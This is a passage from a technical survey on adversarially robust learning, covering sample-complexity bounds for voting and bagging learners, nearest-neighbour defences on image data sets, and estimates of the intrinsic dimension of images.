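The 2026 bounds of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri hold for every data distribution, unlike the results on Gaussian clouds and on separated classes with flat boundaries. These bounds compare the learner with the best classifier in a fixed class. Up to a constant factor, they match the bounds for learning without an attacker, but the learner has to output a majority vote over many classifiers instead of a single one.

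### The learning problem

The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension v of the class, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can split in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can do this for three points that are not in a row, but not for any four points, so v = 3. Flat boundaries in d dimensions have v = d + 1. If there is no attacker and some classifier in the class makes no errors, a learner needs on the order of v/a examples to reach error a. Any rule that picks a classifier with no training errors needs at most a logarithmic factor more.

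With an attacker, the learner also knows the set U(x) of versions of each input x that the attacker is allowed to produce. The problem is realisable if some classifier in the class has zero robust error. In that case, robust empirical risk minimisation picks a classifier that is correct on every allowed version of every training example.

The usual argument for this rule is that, with enough examples, every classifier in the class has about the same robust error on the training set as on new data. This is true if the robust errors also have a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many examples the class can get robustly right or wrong in every combination. This dimension can be much larger than v.

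### A class on which robust training fails

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives an example of a class with v = 1 on which no learner that outputs a member of the class can succeed, however much data it has.

The construction starts with 3m points whose correct label is +1, spaced far enough apart that the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap. For every choice of m balls, there is a classifier that labels one new point in each chosen ball −1 and everything else +1. No two classifiers label the same point −1.

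Each classifier labels all 3m original points correctly. It mislabels only m isolated points, but an attacker can move a third of the original points onto them, so it has robust errors on that third.

The VC dimension is 1 because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. If one classifier labels both points −1, no other classifier labels just one of them −1.

Now suppose the data is spread evenly over 2m of the 3m points, and the learner isn't told which. The classifier in the class whose faults all lie in the other m balls has no robust error. After m examples, the learner has seen at most m of the points, and it has to output a classifier that is wrong in m balls. Even if it avoids all the balls it has seen, on average at least half of its faults fall on points that carry data. Its average robust error is therefore at least 25%.

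More than m examples would help, so Montasser and colleagues combined the classes for all values of m into one, after a small change that keeps v at 1. For this combined class, whatever the number of examples, there is a distribution that requires more.

A classifier that always answers +1 would be perfectly robust on these data, but it is not in the class. A majority vote of any three different classifiers with the same m also answers +1 throughout the balls, since no two of them are wrong at the same point.

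### When a single classifier is enough

The attacker in this construction uses ordinary norm balls, so the failure comes from the unusual class of classifiers. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a learner restricted to a given class succeeds if both the class and the set of regions within the attacker's reach of each classifier's boundary have finite VC dimension. Classifiers with flat boundaries meet this condition under norm-ball attacks. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any neural network architecture in use behaves like the class in this construction.

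Digital images also limit the failure, because the attacker has only finitely many choices. Under the usual ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, each of the 3,072 values can take at most 17 levels, so U(x) has at most 17^3072 members. An earlier bound that Montasser cites shows that if U(x) never has more than s members, robust empirical risk minimisation succeeds with order v·ln(s)/a examples, up to smaller logarithmic factors. For this attack, ln(s) is about 8,700. A single classifier is therefore enough eventually, but it could take thousands of times more data. The bad class needs a new point for every classifier that is wrong in a given ball, and balls of this size contain enough points for m up to about 4,500.

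Hanneke and Shaeiri give another condition, under which a single classifier from the class can replace a majority vote. The projection number of a class is the smallest P ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with the majority at every point where fewer than 1/P of the collection disagrees with it. If P is finite, a learner restricted to the class needs at most order (P·v·ln P + ln(1/ζ))/a examples to succeed with probability 1 − ζ. For the bad class, P is infinite, because the majority vote of a large collection is +1 everywhere in the balls and no classifier in the class is +1 everywhere there.

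### The voting learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues also proved that a learner that may combine classifiers succeeds on every class with finite v, whatever U is.

1. Run robust empirical risk minimisation on every small group of training examples, with group size of order v.
2. Treat every allowed version of every training example as a data point of its own. This can give infinitely many points, so keep only one for each pattern of labels that the classifiers from step 1 produce.
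3. Give each point a weight and choose a classifier that is right on more than two thirds of the total weight. Then raise the weight of the points it gets wrong and repeat. This procedure is called boosting, and it continues until more than half of the chosen classifiers are right at every point.
4. Thin out the chosen classifiers as far as possible without losing the majority at any point.

The number of classifiers left in step 4 is of the order of the dual VC dimension v*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers in the VC dimension. It is the largest number of classifiers for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. Two crossing lines divide the plane into four regions, one for each pattern of two labels. Three lines make at most seven regions, fewer than the eight patterns of three labels, so v* = 2 for straight lines in the plane.

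The final vote depends on only order v·v* of the n training examples, yet it correctly classifies every allowed version of all n. A classifier determined by so few examples is unlikely to fit all the others by luck, so its robust error on new data must be small. This argument gives a sample size of order v·v*/a, up to logarithmic factors.

For flat boundaries, v* is about as large as v, but for some classes it is 2^(v+1) − 1. With v = 10 and a = 1%, v/a is 1,000 and v·v*/a can be about 2 million. The computation is also infeasible, since step 1 takes about nᵛ training runs, or 10³⁰ for 1,000 examples and v = 10.

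### Bagging

Both 2026 papers replace boosting with bagging, a 1996 method that runs the same training procedure on many random resamplings of the data and combines the resulting classifiers by vote.

Montasser draws a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1, then draws t examples with replacement from the first t, and runs robust empirical risk minimisation on them. The learner repeats this order v* + ln(1/ζ) times and outputs the majority vote. In the realisable case, with probability at least 1 − ζ, its robust error is at most of order

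(v + ln(1/ζ)) / n.

It therefore needs on the order of v/a examples for a fixed ζ, and v* affects only the number of training runs. These runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, unlike the rounds of boosting.

The proof uses the fact that an attacker can exploit the particular faults of a single classifier, but to defeat a vote must find one altered input that fools at least half of the members. Montasser fixes in advance, for each input x, the allowed version that the largest share of robust minimisers mislabel. Each minimiser is then an ordinary learner on the altered data, with the same VC dimension and no training errors, so ordinary learning theory applies. Therefore, for most inputs, no allowed version fools more than a small share of the minimisers.

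Hanneke and Shaeiri instead keep each training example with probability 1/2, and take the vote over all 2ⁿ subsets. They obtain the same bound in the realisable case. They also cover the case in which every classifier in the class has some robust error. If R is the lowest robust error in the class, their learner exceeds R by at most order

√( R·(v + ln(1/ζ)) / n ) + (v + ln(1/ζ)) / n.

It therefore needs at most order (v + ln(1/ζ))/a² examples to come within a of the best classifier. If the attacker can do nothing, so that U(x) contains only x, the problem is ordinary learning, where these rates were already known to be optimal up to a constant factor. Montasser's bound for this case is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

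When R is above zero, a robust minimiser can be wrong even on examples it trained on, and half the votes is no longer a reliable cut-off. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore set aside part of the data and use it to choose the share of votes a label needs.

### The counting proof

The short proof for the realisable case depends on the fact that a classifier trained with an example is right on all allowed versions of that example. Errors on those versions can therefore come only from training runs that omitted the example.

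Given n examples, we leave out each one in turn, train the vote on the rest, and check whether an attacker can alter the missing example so that the vote mislabels it. Suppose the attacker succeeds for q of the examples. For each of these, we pick one altered version that the vote mislabels, and we call these q altered inputs the traps.

*Many subsets make many errors.* Consider the trap of one such example. Half of all 2ⁿ subsets omit the example, and these are exactly the subsets that took part in the vote. At least half of their classifiers are wrong at the trap, which is a quarter of all subsets. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the traps. This would be impossible if fewer than 1/16 of the subsets gave classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more traps, because the average would then be below

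q/16 + (15/16)·(q/5) = q/4.

The classifiers cannot all make different errors, because a class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)ᵛ patterns of right and wrong answers on q traps when q is at least v. So at least a fraction 1/(16·(eq/v)ᵛ) of all subsets must produce the same pattern, with at least q/5 errors.

*Few subsets can make the same errors.* Every subset that gives this pattern omits every example whose traps the pattern gets wrong. There are at least q/5 such examples, so at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets omit them all.

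Together these give

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/v)ᵛ.

The left-hand side grows exponentially in q, while the right-hand side grows only as a power of q, so q cannot be large. Hanneke and Shaeiri calculate that q is at most 60v, regardless of the number of examples.

This gives a bound for new data if we draw n + 1 random examples and treat one as the test input. Each example is equally likely to be the test input, so the chance of a robust error on it is at most 60v/(n + 1). For the bad class, where v = 1, a vote trained on 6,000 examples has an average robust error below 1%. Any learner restricted to the class has an average robust error of at least 25% on some distribution.

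### How many training runs a vote needs

Without an attacker, a vote over three training runs achieves the best possible rate. Montasser proved that robust learning can need far more runs. For every v, there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than v* training runs can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has.

The case v = 1, where v* = 3, shows why. We can describe each input by its label, +1 or −1, and the one classifier, if any, that gets it wrong. Suppose two training runs return classifiers 1 and 2, and the perfectly robust classifier is a third one.

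| Input | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label +1, classifier 1 is wrong | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Label −1, classifier 2 is wrong | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Classifiers 1 and 2 each give the two inputs the same label, although the inputs need opposite labels. The learner has access to the class only through the classifiers that training returns, so it can only guess. If a third classifier is right on both inputs, the majority vote of the three is also right on both.

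Hanneke and Shaeiri's vote over 2ⁿ subsets can't be computed for realistic n, but voting over a random selection of subsets approximates it. This takes on the order of v* + ln(n/ζ) runs for each portion of the data on which their method takes a vote.

### Competing with a slightly larger ball

Before 2026, some researchers made the problem easier by adding tolerance. The attacker has radius ε, but the learner only has to do as well as the best classifier does at the larger radius (1 + γ)ε. The best earlier sample bound contained the term d·ln(1 + 1/γ), which is about 7,400 for CIFAR-10 images and γ = 0.1. Montasser's bound of order v/a removes this term and needs no tolerance. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a proof that, even with tolerance, a learner that must choose a single classifier from the class can still fail when v = 1. A tolerant version of robust empirical risk minimisation works for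 classes that meet extra geometric conditions.

### Why the Gaussian lower bound still holds

The 2026 results compare the hardest distribution for robust learning with the hardest distribution for ordinary learning. The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues is hard for neither, so those results are consistent with robust learning needing more data than ordinary learning in that model.

In d = 10,000 dimensions, for example, flat boundaries have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution needs at least on the order of 10,000 examples, with or without an attacker. On the Gaussian clouds, one example gave 1% ordinary error and six gave 1% robust error, so robustness took several times more data but still far less than the worst case.

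Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closer to the limit with separated classes, for which they prove a lower bound of order d/n on robust error. For flat boundaries this is the same order as v/n, so a vote's robust error is guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the best possible. Ordinary learning was easier on the same distributions, so the claim that robust learning is no harder than ordinary learning applies only to the worst case, and robust learning may still be harder on a particular data set.

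### Nearest neighbours and real networks

The bounds give no guarantee for nearest-neighbour classifiers, because v is infinite for them. A nearest-neighbour classifier can produce any labelling of any set of points by storing the points with those labels.

Limiting the number of stored points to N makes v finite, but v is still at least N. If a robust classifier of this kind has to store a cover of the data manifold, N grows exponentially with the manifold dimension k, and so does v/a. The distribution-free theory avoids this growth only if a much smaller class also contains a robust classifier.

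Robust learning can be possible even when v is infinite. Montasser and colleagues give the extreme case of an attacker who can turn any input into any other. Only a classifier that always gives the same label can then be robust, so in the realisable case one example is enough to learn it, even if the hypothesis class contains every possible classifier. The density conditions for nearest neighbours also need no limit on v, because they use the distance between classes instead.

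For neural networks, v is finite but usually at least of the order of the number of weights. WideResNet-28-10, a common design for CIFAR-10, has about 36 million weights, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. So v/n is far above 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. The corresponding bound for ordinary learning also guarantees nothing at this size, so it doesn't explain why large networks do well on new images.

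The theorems also assume that training finds the classifier with the fewest robust errors in a fixed class. Adversarial training only approximates this, and it minimises a loss instead of the number of errors. The counting proof requires every classifier to be right on all allowed versions of its training examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on densely sampled planes, and the networks did not achieve this even on such simple data.

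Other work tries to bound the gap between training and test error for a single network through its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. Earlier bounds of this kind for adversarial training grew with the network's depth and width. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) shows that the difference between the adversarial and the ordinary complexity need not depend on either. However, its bound on the test error relies on an allowance that shrinks only as n^(−1/d), about as slowly as a cover becomes finer, compared with the usual n^(−1/2).

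### Votes over adversarially trained networks

Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017) bagged adversarially trained networks long before the theory was developed. In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, they trained ten small networks on bootstrap samples and averaged their outputs. On CIFAR-10, a single adversarially trained network had 17.8% accuracy under a one-step attack, while the ensemble had 50.1%.

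The attacks were too weak for these figures to show much about robustness. Under an eight-step attack, bagged networks scored 71.7% without adversarial training and 70.2% with it, although ordinarily trained networks have almost no robust accuracy under strong attacks. The eight-step attack also lowered accuracy more when it followed the gradient of one network than when it followed the average gradient of all ten, which suggests that it was far from finding the worst perturbation for the ensemble.

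Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used stronger attacks but no resampling in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*. They combined networks trained with standard adversarial training, with TRADES and with MART, a variant that takes into account whether the network already labels an example correctly. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Three networks combined | Best single network | Combination |
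|---|---|---|
| All TRADES, outputs added | 54.1% | 56.4% |
| All MART, outputs added | 54.9% | 55.7% |
| One of each kind, outputs added | 54.9% | 51.9% |
| One of each kind, majority vote | 54.9% | 57.3% |

Adding the outputs of different kinds of network made results worse, because one confidently wrong network could outweigh two correct ones. A majority vote, which the theorems use, avoids this. The best vote over three of seven published defences reached 59.8%.

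A vote among networks has no gradient for an attack to follow, so Devvrit and colleagues designed attacks specifically for votes. One of these attacks repeatedly targets the least confident network among those that still give the right label. A better attack could lower the figures for the votes.

Other experiments showed gains of similar size. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) reports a robust accuracy of about 49% for an ensemble whose most robust member reached 43.9% alone. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), picking one of eight independently trained networks at random for each input raised robust accuracy from about 62% by less than 3 percentage points.

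These gains are small, whereas on the bad class a vote over three classifiers can remove every error, because no two classifiers are wrong at the same point. Adversarially trained networks, however, share many weak points. Devvrit and colleagues attacked the two networks in each pair separately and measured the cosine of the angle between the two perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine averaged between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the training methods, and was highest for networks trained in the same way.

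Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, measured how much error a vote among networks could remove. They adversarially trained networks on separate halves of the training data and split the test error into variance, which comes from differences between the networks, and bias, which remains in their average prediction. Combining networks reduces only the variance. On CIFAR-10 and two other image sets, bias was the larger part and grew with the training radius. Most of these measurements were on unaltered images, so they are only indirect evidence about robust error.

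Resampling also gives each network less data to train on, a drawback that is hidden in the theorems' constants. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's subsets contain about half. If data is already scarce, this loss could cancel the gain from voting. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether their method would make adversarially trained networks more robust on new data.

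## Nearest-neighbour defences on images

The distribution-free bounds give no guarantee for nearest neighbours, so the case for using them on images depends on the density condition, δ < 2(ρ − ε). A rough check using published measurements shows that the classes in standard image sets are far enough apart for the usual attacks, but the training images are much too sparse to meet the condition.

### Distances between classes

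*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest of these distances. The reach can't be more than half the smallest distance between training images. (Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of ImageNet's classes.)

| Data set | Attack radius ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Reach ρ, at most |
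|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The reach exceeds the attack radius in every row, and for MNIST it also exceeds the more common radius of 0.3. These figures leave out a few noisy images and some duplicates with conflicting labels. Including the duplicates would reduce the reach to zero.

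A finite sample can only overestimate the smallest distance between classes, because adding images can reduce that distance but not increase it. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) used subsets of 10,000 images and found smallest ℓ2 distances of 3.03 for MNIST and 3.61 for CIFAR-10. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, found smaller distances of 2.40 and 2.83 in the training sets. The 2020 paper also reports a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. The reach is half that distance, 0.035, which is barely above 8/255.

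The choice of norm also matters. Against the usual ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, the guarantee for ℓ2 neighbours holds only if classes are at least 3.5 apart in ℓ2 distance. The closest two classes are nearer than that, so even unlimited training data would not give the guarantee for all ten classes. Most pairs of classes are probably far enough apart, since the smallest distance between two classes averages 5.06 across pairs.

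### Distances to the nearest training image

The cover radius δ is harder to measure, but the classifier's mistakes give a lower bound. If the nearest-neighbour rule mislabels an unaltered CIFAR-10 test image, the closest training image belongs to another class. That training image is at least 2.84 away in ℓ2, the smallest distance in the data between images of different classes. The closest training image of the correct class must be at least as far away. The table applies this argument to the measurements of Park and colleagues.

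| Data set and norm | Smallest distance from a test image to another class | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Test images at least this far from their own class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 2.78 | 96.9% | 3.1% or more |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.81 | 78.9% | 21.1% or more |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.84 | 35.5% | 64.5% or more |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.22 | 18.2% | 81.8% or more |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. If the density condition held, accuracy on unaltered images would be perfect. It is below 100% in all four rows, so the condition does not hold in any of them.

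*Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) gives a more direct figure for held-out images. The mean squared difference between a held-out CIFAR-10 image and its nearest training image averages 0.1284 per pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. This corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 9.9 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the same calculation gives about 3.7 for MNIST. The nearest image can be of any class, so distances within the class are at least as large. The cover radius is larger still because it is a maximum, not an average.

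For an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour condition requires δ < 2(1.42 − 0.5), or about 1.8. The δ of the actual cover is more than five times this limit. The ball-based learner needs δ ≤ 0.9, which is less than a tenth of the actual value.

Well-separated classes can still have such a coarse cover because images of one class differ in many ways unrelated to the label. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it by 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, about twice the distance between the closest images of different classes. Position, background and lighting add similar differences.

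The two parallel plates show the same effect. With k = 20 and sides of length 20, two random points are typically 36.5 apart if they are on the same plate and 36.6 apart if they are on different plates. The gap of 2 between the plates is enough for a perfectly robust boundary, but it hardly affects which of a few thousand random training points is closest.

Park and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and propose a condition called alignment, which requires every class to have a diameter smaller than its distance from the other classes. Alignment guarantees perfect nearest-neighbour accuracy, but it is much stricter than a density condition. The circles of radius 1 and 3 violate it, since the outer circle has a diameter of 6 and the gap is 2, yet a nearest-neighbour classifier with a moderately dense sample classifies them robustly.

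### How many dimensions images have

The cost of a finer cover depends on the manifold dimension k. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated k from distances to neighbours. If data are spread evenly over a k-dimensional surface, the number of points within distance t of an image grows as tᵏ. In high dimensions, most of an image's nearest neighbours are therefore at similar distances. With Tⱼ as the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at one image is

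k ≈ [ (1/(K − 1)) · Σ ln(T_K/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs over j from 1 to K − 1. An average log ratio of 0.05, for example, gives a dimension of 20. Pope and colleagues averaged the log ratios over all images before inverting, and used K from 3 to 20.

| Data set | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 to 13 |
| SVHN | 9 to 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet | 26 to 43 |

They checked the method on dog pictures from an image generator with 10 free inputs, so the pictures' dimension could be at most 10, and the estimates settled near 10. They also trained networks to tell two generated dog breeds apart. Raising the number of free inputs from 16 to 128 increased the number of examples needed to reach a given ordinary test error, while changing the image size had little effect. That experiment did not involve attacks, and Haldar and colleagues found that image size does seem to matter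 under attack.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, give much higher estimates of k. They learn the direction from a noisy image back towards the data. Close to a smooth manifold, these directions are nearly perpendicular to it, so about d − k of them are independent. For MNIST, *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the figures of Pope and colleagues as severe underestimates. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) also used this approach and found large differences between classes, so a single k may not describe a whole data set.

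The disagreement has several causes. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) points out that neighbour-based estimators scale poorly with the size of the data set. In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away, so they no longer lie within the small, evenly filled region that the formula assumes. This biases the estimates downward, which is why Salvatore and colleagues treat their two-neighbour estimates as lower bounds.

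The bias disappears with unlimited data. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proved that their estimator converges to the true dimension for any distribution on a smooth manifold whose density is bounded above and bounded away from zero. For finite samples, they calibrate it on simulated data of known dimension, using dimensions between 10 and 40 for most of their real data sets. They note that the chosen range affects accuracy.

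Differences in contrast can also make dimension estimates too low. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, simulated 70-dimensional data in which the points varied in overall size, much as images vary in contrast. A method that combines distances and angles estimated 22.8 dimensions. After they divided out the sizes, it estimated 71.9. Noise pushes estimates up towards d because it spreads the data in every direction.

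*Energy Matching* (2025) notes that diffusion-based estimates become unreliable on the manifold itself because diffusion models do not learn the required directions at zero noise.

The two approaches also measure the data's spread at different scales. Neighbour-based methods use the distances between existing images, while diffusion models can detect much finer variation. A cover may therefore need increasingly many balls as their radius shrinks from the first scale to the second.

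### The cost of a fine enough cover

By the power law for covers, halving δ requires 2ᵏ times as many training points, which is about a million times as many for k = 20. The table uses the neighbour-based range for CIFAR-10 and takes the current cover radius to be 9.9. The true radius is larger, so this value favours nearest neighbour.

| Dimension k | Factor for halving δ | Factor for reducing δ from 9.9 to 1.8 |
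|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 26 | 67 million | 10¹⁹ |

With k = 20, the training set would have to grow from 50,000 images to more than 10¹⁹. Even for MNIST, using the diffusion-based estimate of k = 66 for the digit 1, halving the nearest-neighbour distance once would require 7 × 10¹⁹ times as many images.

These numbers are for a guarantee that covers every possible image, and they are based on the distance between the closest pair of classes. Most images are farther than that from other classes, so a classifier could be robust on most of them with much less data. But nearest neighbour on raw pixels is far from even this weaker goal, since it correctly classifies only 35.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

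### Blind spots of adversarially trained networks

A sparse training set may also hurt adversarially trained networks. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured each test image's average distance to its five nearest training images, comparing images by the outputs of a late network layer. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded more often on test images farther from the training data. This held whether the network used to measure distance had ordinary or adversarial training.

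This is a correlation, and unusual images may be hard to classify for other reasons. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues lowered the contrast of MNIST digits and in some cases brightened them, then attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained with a radius of 0.3. Accuracy on the altered digits stayed above 98% without an attack, but the success rate of attacks rose from 9.7% to as much as 99.95%.

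Zhang and colleagues called the altered digits blind spots, meaning valid images in regions the training data do not cover. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation based on the training balls. The changes turn the black background slightly grey, and the attack then moves it further from black. The third column of the table adds these two movements to show how far from black an attacked background pixel can end up.

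| Background shift | Attack radius | Total | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 94.9% |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 99.6% |

Success rises steadily with the total, even where the attack gets weaker, and the paper's other MNIST results fit this pattern. The network is robust up to almost exactly the radius of its training balls and fails just beyond it, which agrees with its collapse at ε = 0.4 on unaltered digits.

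Distance in the network's features explains less. The altered digits were hardly farther from the training data in these features than the originals, so Zhang and colleagues could not use this distance to detect them reliably. On Fashion-MNIST, with a training radius of 0.1, a similar change raised the attack's success rate from 6.4% to 62.6%.

They concluded that adversarial training can't scale to data of high intrinsic dimension, because no practical training set covers all the blind spots. The results on the digits support the narrower claim that robustness can end at the edge of the balls. A training set that included images at different contrasts would remove this weakness without densely covering all images.

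### Nearest neighbour against borrowed attacks

MNIST is the natural first test because its training set covers the data less coarsely and nearest neighbour has high ordinary accuracy on it. In 2018, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used the basic iterative method to make ℓ∞ adversarial examples against the network of Mądry and colleagues, then gave the same images to a nearest-neighbour classifier. The two classifiers were about equally accurate up to ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.5, nearest neighbour labelled 78% of the images correctly and the network 0%.

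The 78% was measured against an attack that targeted the network, so it is not a robust accuracy. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit image the same grey, so no classifier's true robust accuracy can exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also attacked nearest neighbour directly. Their attack repeatedly finds the closest training images, then moves the input away from those of its own class and towards the others. The attack fooled nearest neighbour, but the network usually gave the resulting images the same label as the originals.

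Some of these images had begun to look like digits of the new class. In one case, the network was 91% confident that an altered 0 was still a 0, although Khoury and Hadfield-Menell thought most people would call it an 8. They took this as evidence that nearest neighbour's boundary is closer to the human one. It is also a problem for the test, because an image no longer has a clear correct label if the attack changes which digit people see.

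### Finding the smallest attack exactly

With K = 1 and ℓ2 distance, one can calculate the smallest successful attack without relying on gradients. Let x be the test image, y a training image of its class and z a training image of another class. The attacker has to bring x closer to some z than to every y. The distance from x to the surface halfway between y and z is

( ‖x − z‖² − ‖x − y‖² ) / ( 2‖y − z‖ ).

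For a fixed z, the attack must cross this surface for every y, so the largest of these distances is a lower bound on the attack's size. A quadratic program, which finds the shortest move that satisfies a set of linear conditions, gives the exact size for that z. The smallest of these exact sizes over all z is the exact attack radius that x withstands.

For one CIFAR-10 image, a full search covers 45,000 choices of z, each with 5,000 conditions. But the search can skip any z whose lower bound is already above the best attack found.

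The formula also gives a better guarantee than the triangle inequality. Suppose x is at distance 10 from its nearest training image of the right class and 11 from the only image of another class, and these two images are 12 apart. The triangle inequality guarantees robustness up to (11 − 10)/2 = 0.5. The formula gives (121 − 100)/24, or about 0.88.

A larger K makes exact evaluation much harder, because an attacker can cause a misclassification through many groups of K neighbours. Researchers then use approximate attacks, which can overestimate robustness but never underestimate it. Even with K = 1 the overestimate can be large, as Yang and colleagues' exact search showed for the straight-line attack.

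### The comparison of Hagai and Weiss

Hagai and Weiss make the most extensive comparison with adversarial training, in *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier*. Their theorems assume separated classes and guarantee robustness on all test images only with unlimited training data. With a finite training set, the guarantee covers only test images that are clearly closer to a training image of their own class than to any training image of another class.

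Hagai and Weiss split CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST into two-class problems, one for each pair of classes, such as dog against frog. This gave 45 problems per data set and 135 in total. The ℓ∞ attack radius was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for the others. The ℓ2 radius was the ℓ2 length of a change that moves every pixel value by the ℓ∞ radius, which is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 8.4 for the others.

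Nearest neighbour used ℓ2 distance throughout and was compared mainly with networks trained by TRADES. For each problem, the tuned version used whichever of up to 600 settings gave the highest ℓ∞ robust accuracy. The table gives the average test results for the CIFAR-10 pairs.

| Method | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | ℓ2 attack, 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
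| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.2% | 58.5% | 14.1% |
| TRADES, tuned | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| TRADES, trained on both attacks | 94.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary training | 86.0% | 32.5% | 13.5% |

Hagai and Weiss concluded that nearest neighbour is more robust overall because it has the highest average over the two attacks. Preparing the neighbour search for one CIFAR-10 problem took 0.34 seconds, compared with 7,468 seconds for TRADES training.

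Tuned TRADES did better than nearest neighbour on all three data sets against the ℓ∞ attack it had trained for. On the MNIST pairs, its robust accuracy was 97.1%, compared with 79.4% for nearest neighbour. The overall result therefore depends on the ℓ2 attack, which Hagai and Weiss describe as only slightly different. But the ℓ2 radius of 1.74 is far above the usual 0.5, and it lets an attacker change 48 of an image's 3,072 values by 0.25, eight times the ℓ∞ limit.

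Some of the nearest-neighbour figures can't be right. On the MNIST pairs, the reported robust accuracy is 85.4% under ℓ2 attacks of size 8.4 and 79.4% under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3. The ℓ2 attack allows every change that the ℓ∞ attack does, so the ℓ2 figure should be lower.

The ℓ2 figure of 99.4% for MNIST training images is impossible for real digits. To withstand an attack of size 8.4, a training image must be at least 16.8 from every training image of the other class. Two images that far apart differ in at least 282 of their 784 pixels, even if every differing pixel is black in one image and white in the other. A typical digit has only about 150 pixels that are not black, so the true robust accuracy at this radius must be close to zero.

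One possible cause is that FAISS, the search library they used, returns squared distances by default. The CIFAR-10 results do not contradict each other in this way, but they may also be too high if they come from the same calculation.

Hagai and Weiss also tested 69 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench's ℓ∞ list. Nearest neighbour beat almost all of them under the ℓ2 attack of size 1.74, and on training images under the ℓ∞ attack that defines the list, but it did not beat them on test images under that ℓ∞ attack. Nearest neighbour's ordinary accuracy on all ten classes is about 35%, and its robust accuracy can't be higher than that. The list's top entry has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, more than twice as high. Hagai and Weiss do not recommend nearest neighbour on raw pixels for image classification, and suggest looking for neighbours in other feature spaces.

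### Neighbours among network features

A network's late layers represent an image as a few hundred or thousand numbers, called features, which tend to be similar for images of the same class. *OCCAM* (2024) measured unaltered images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and found that its 200 classes are typically well separated in the features of three networks.

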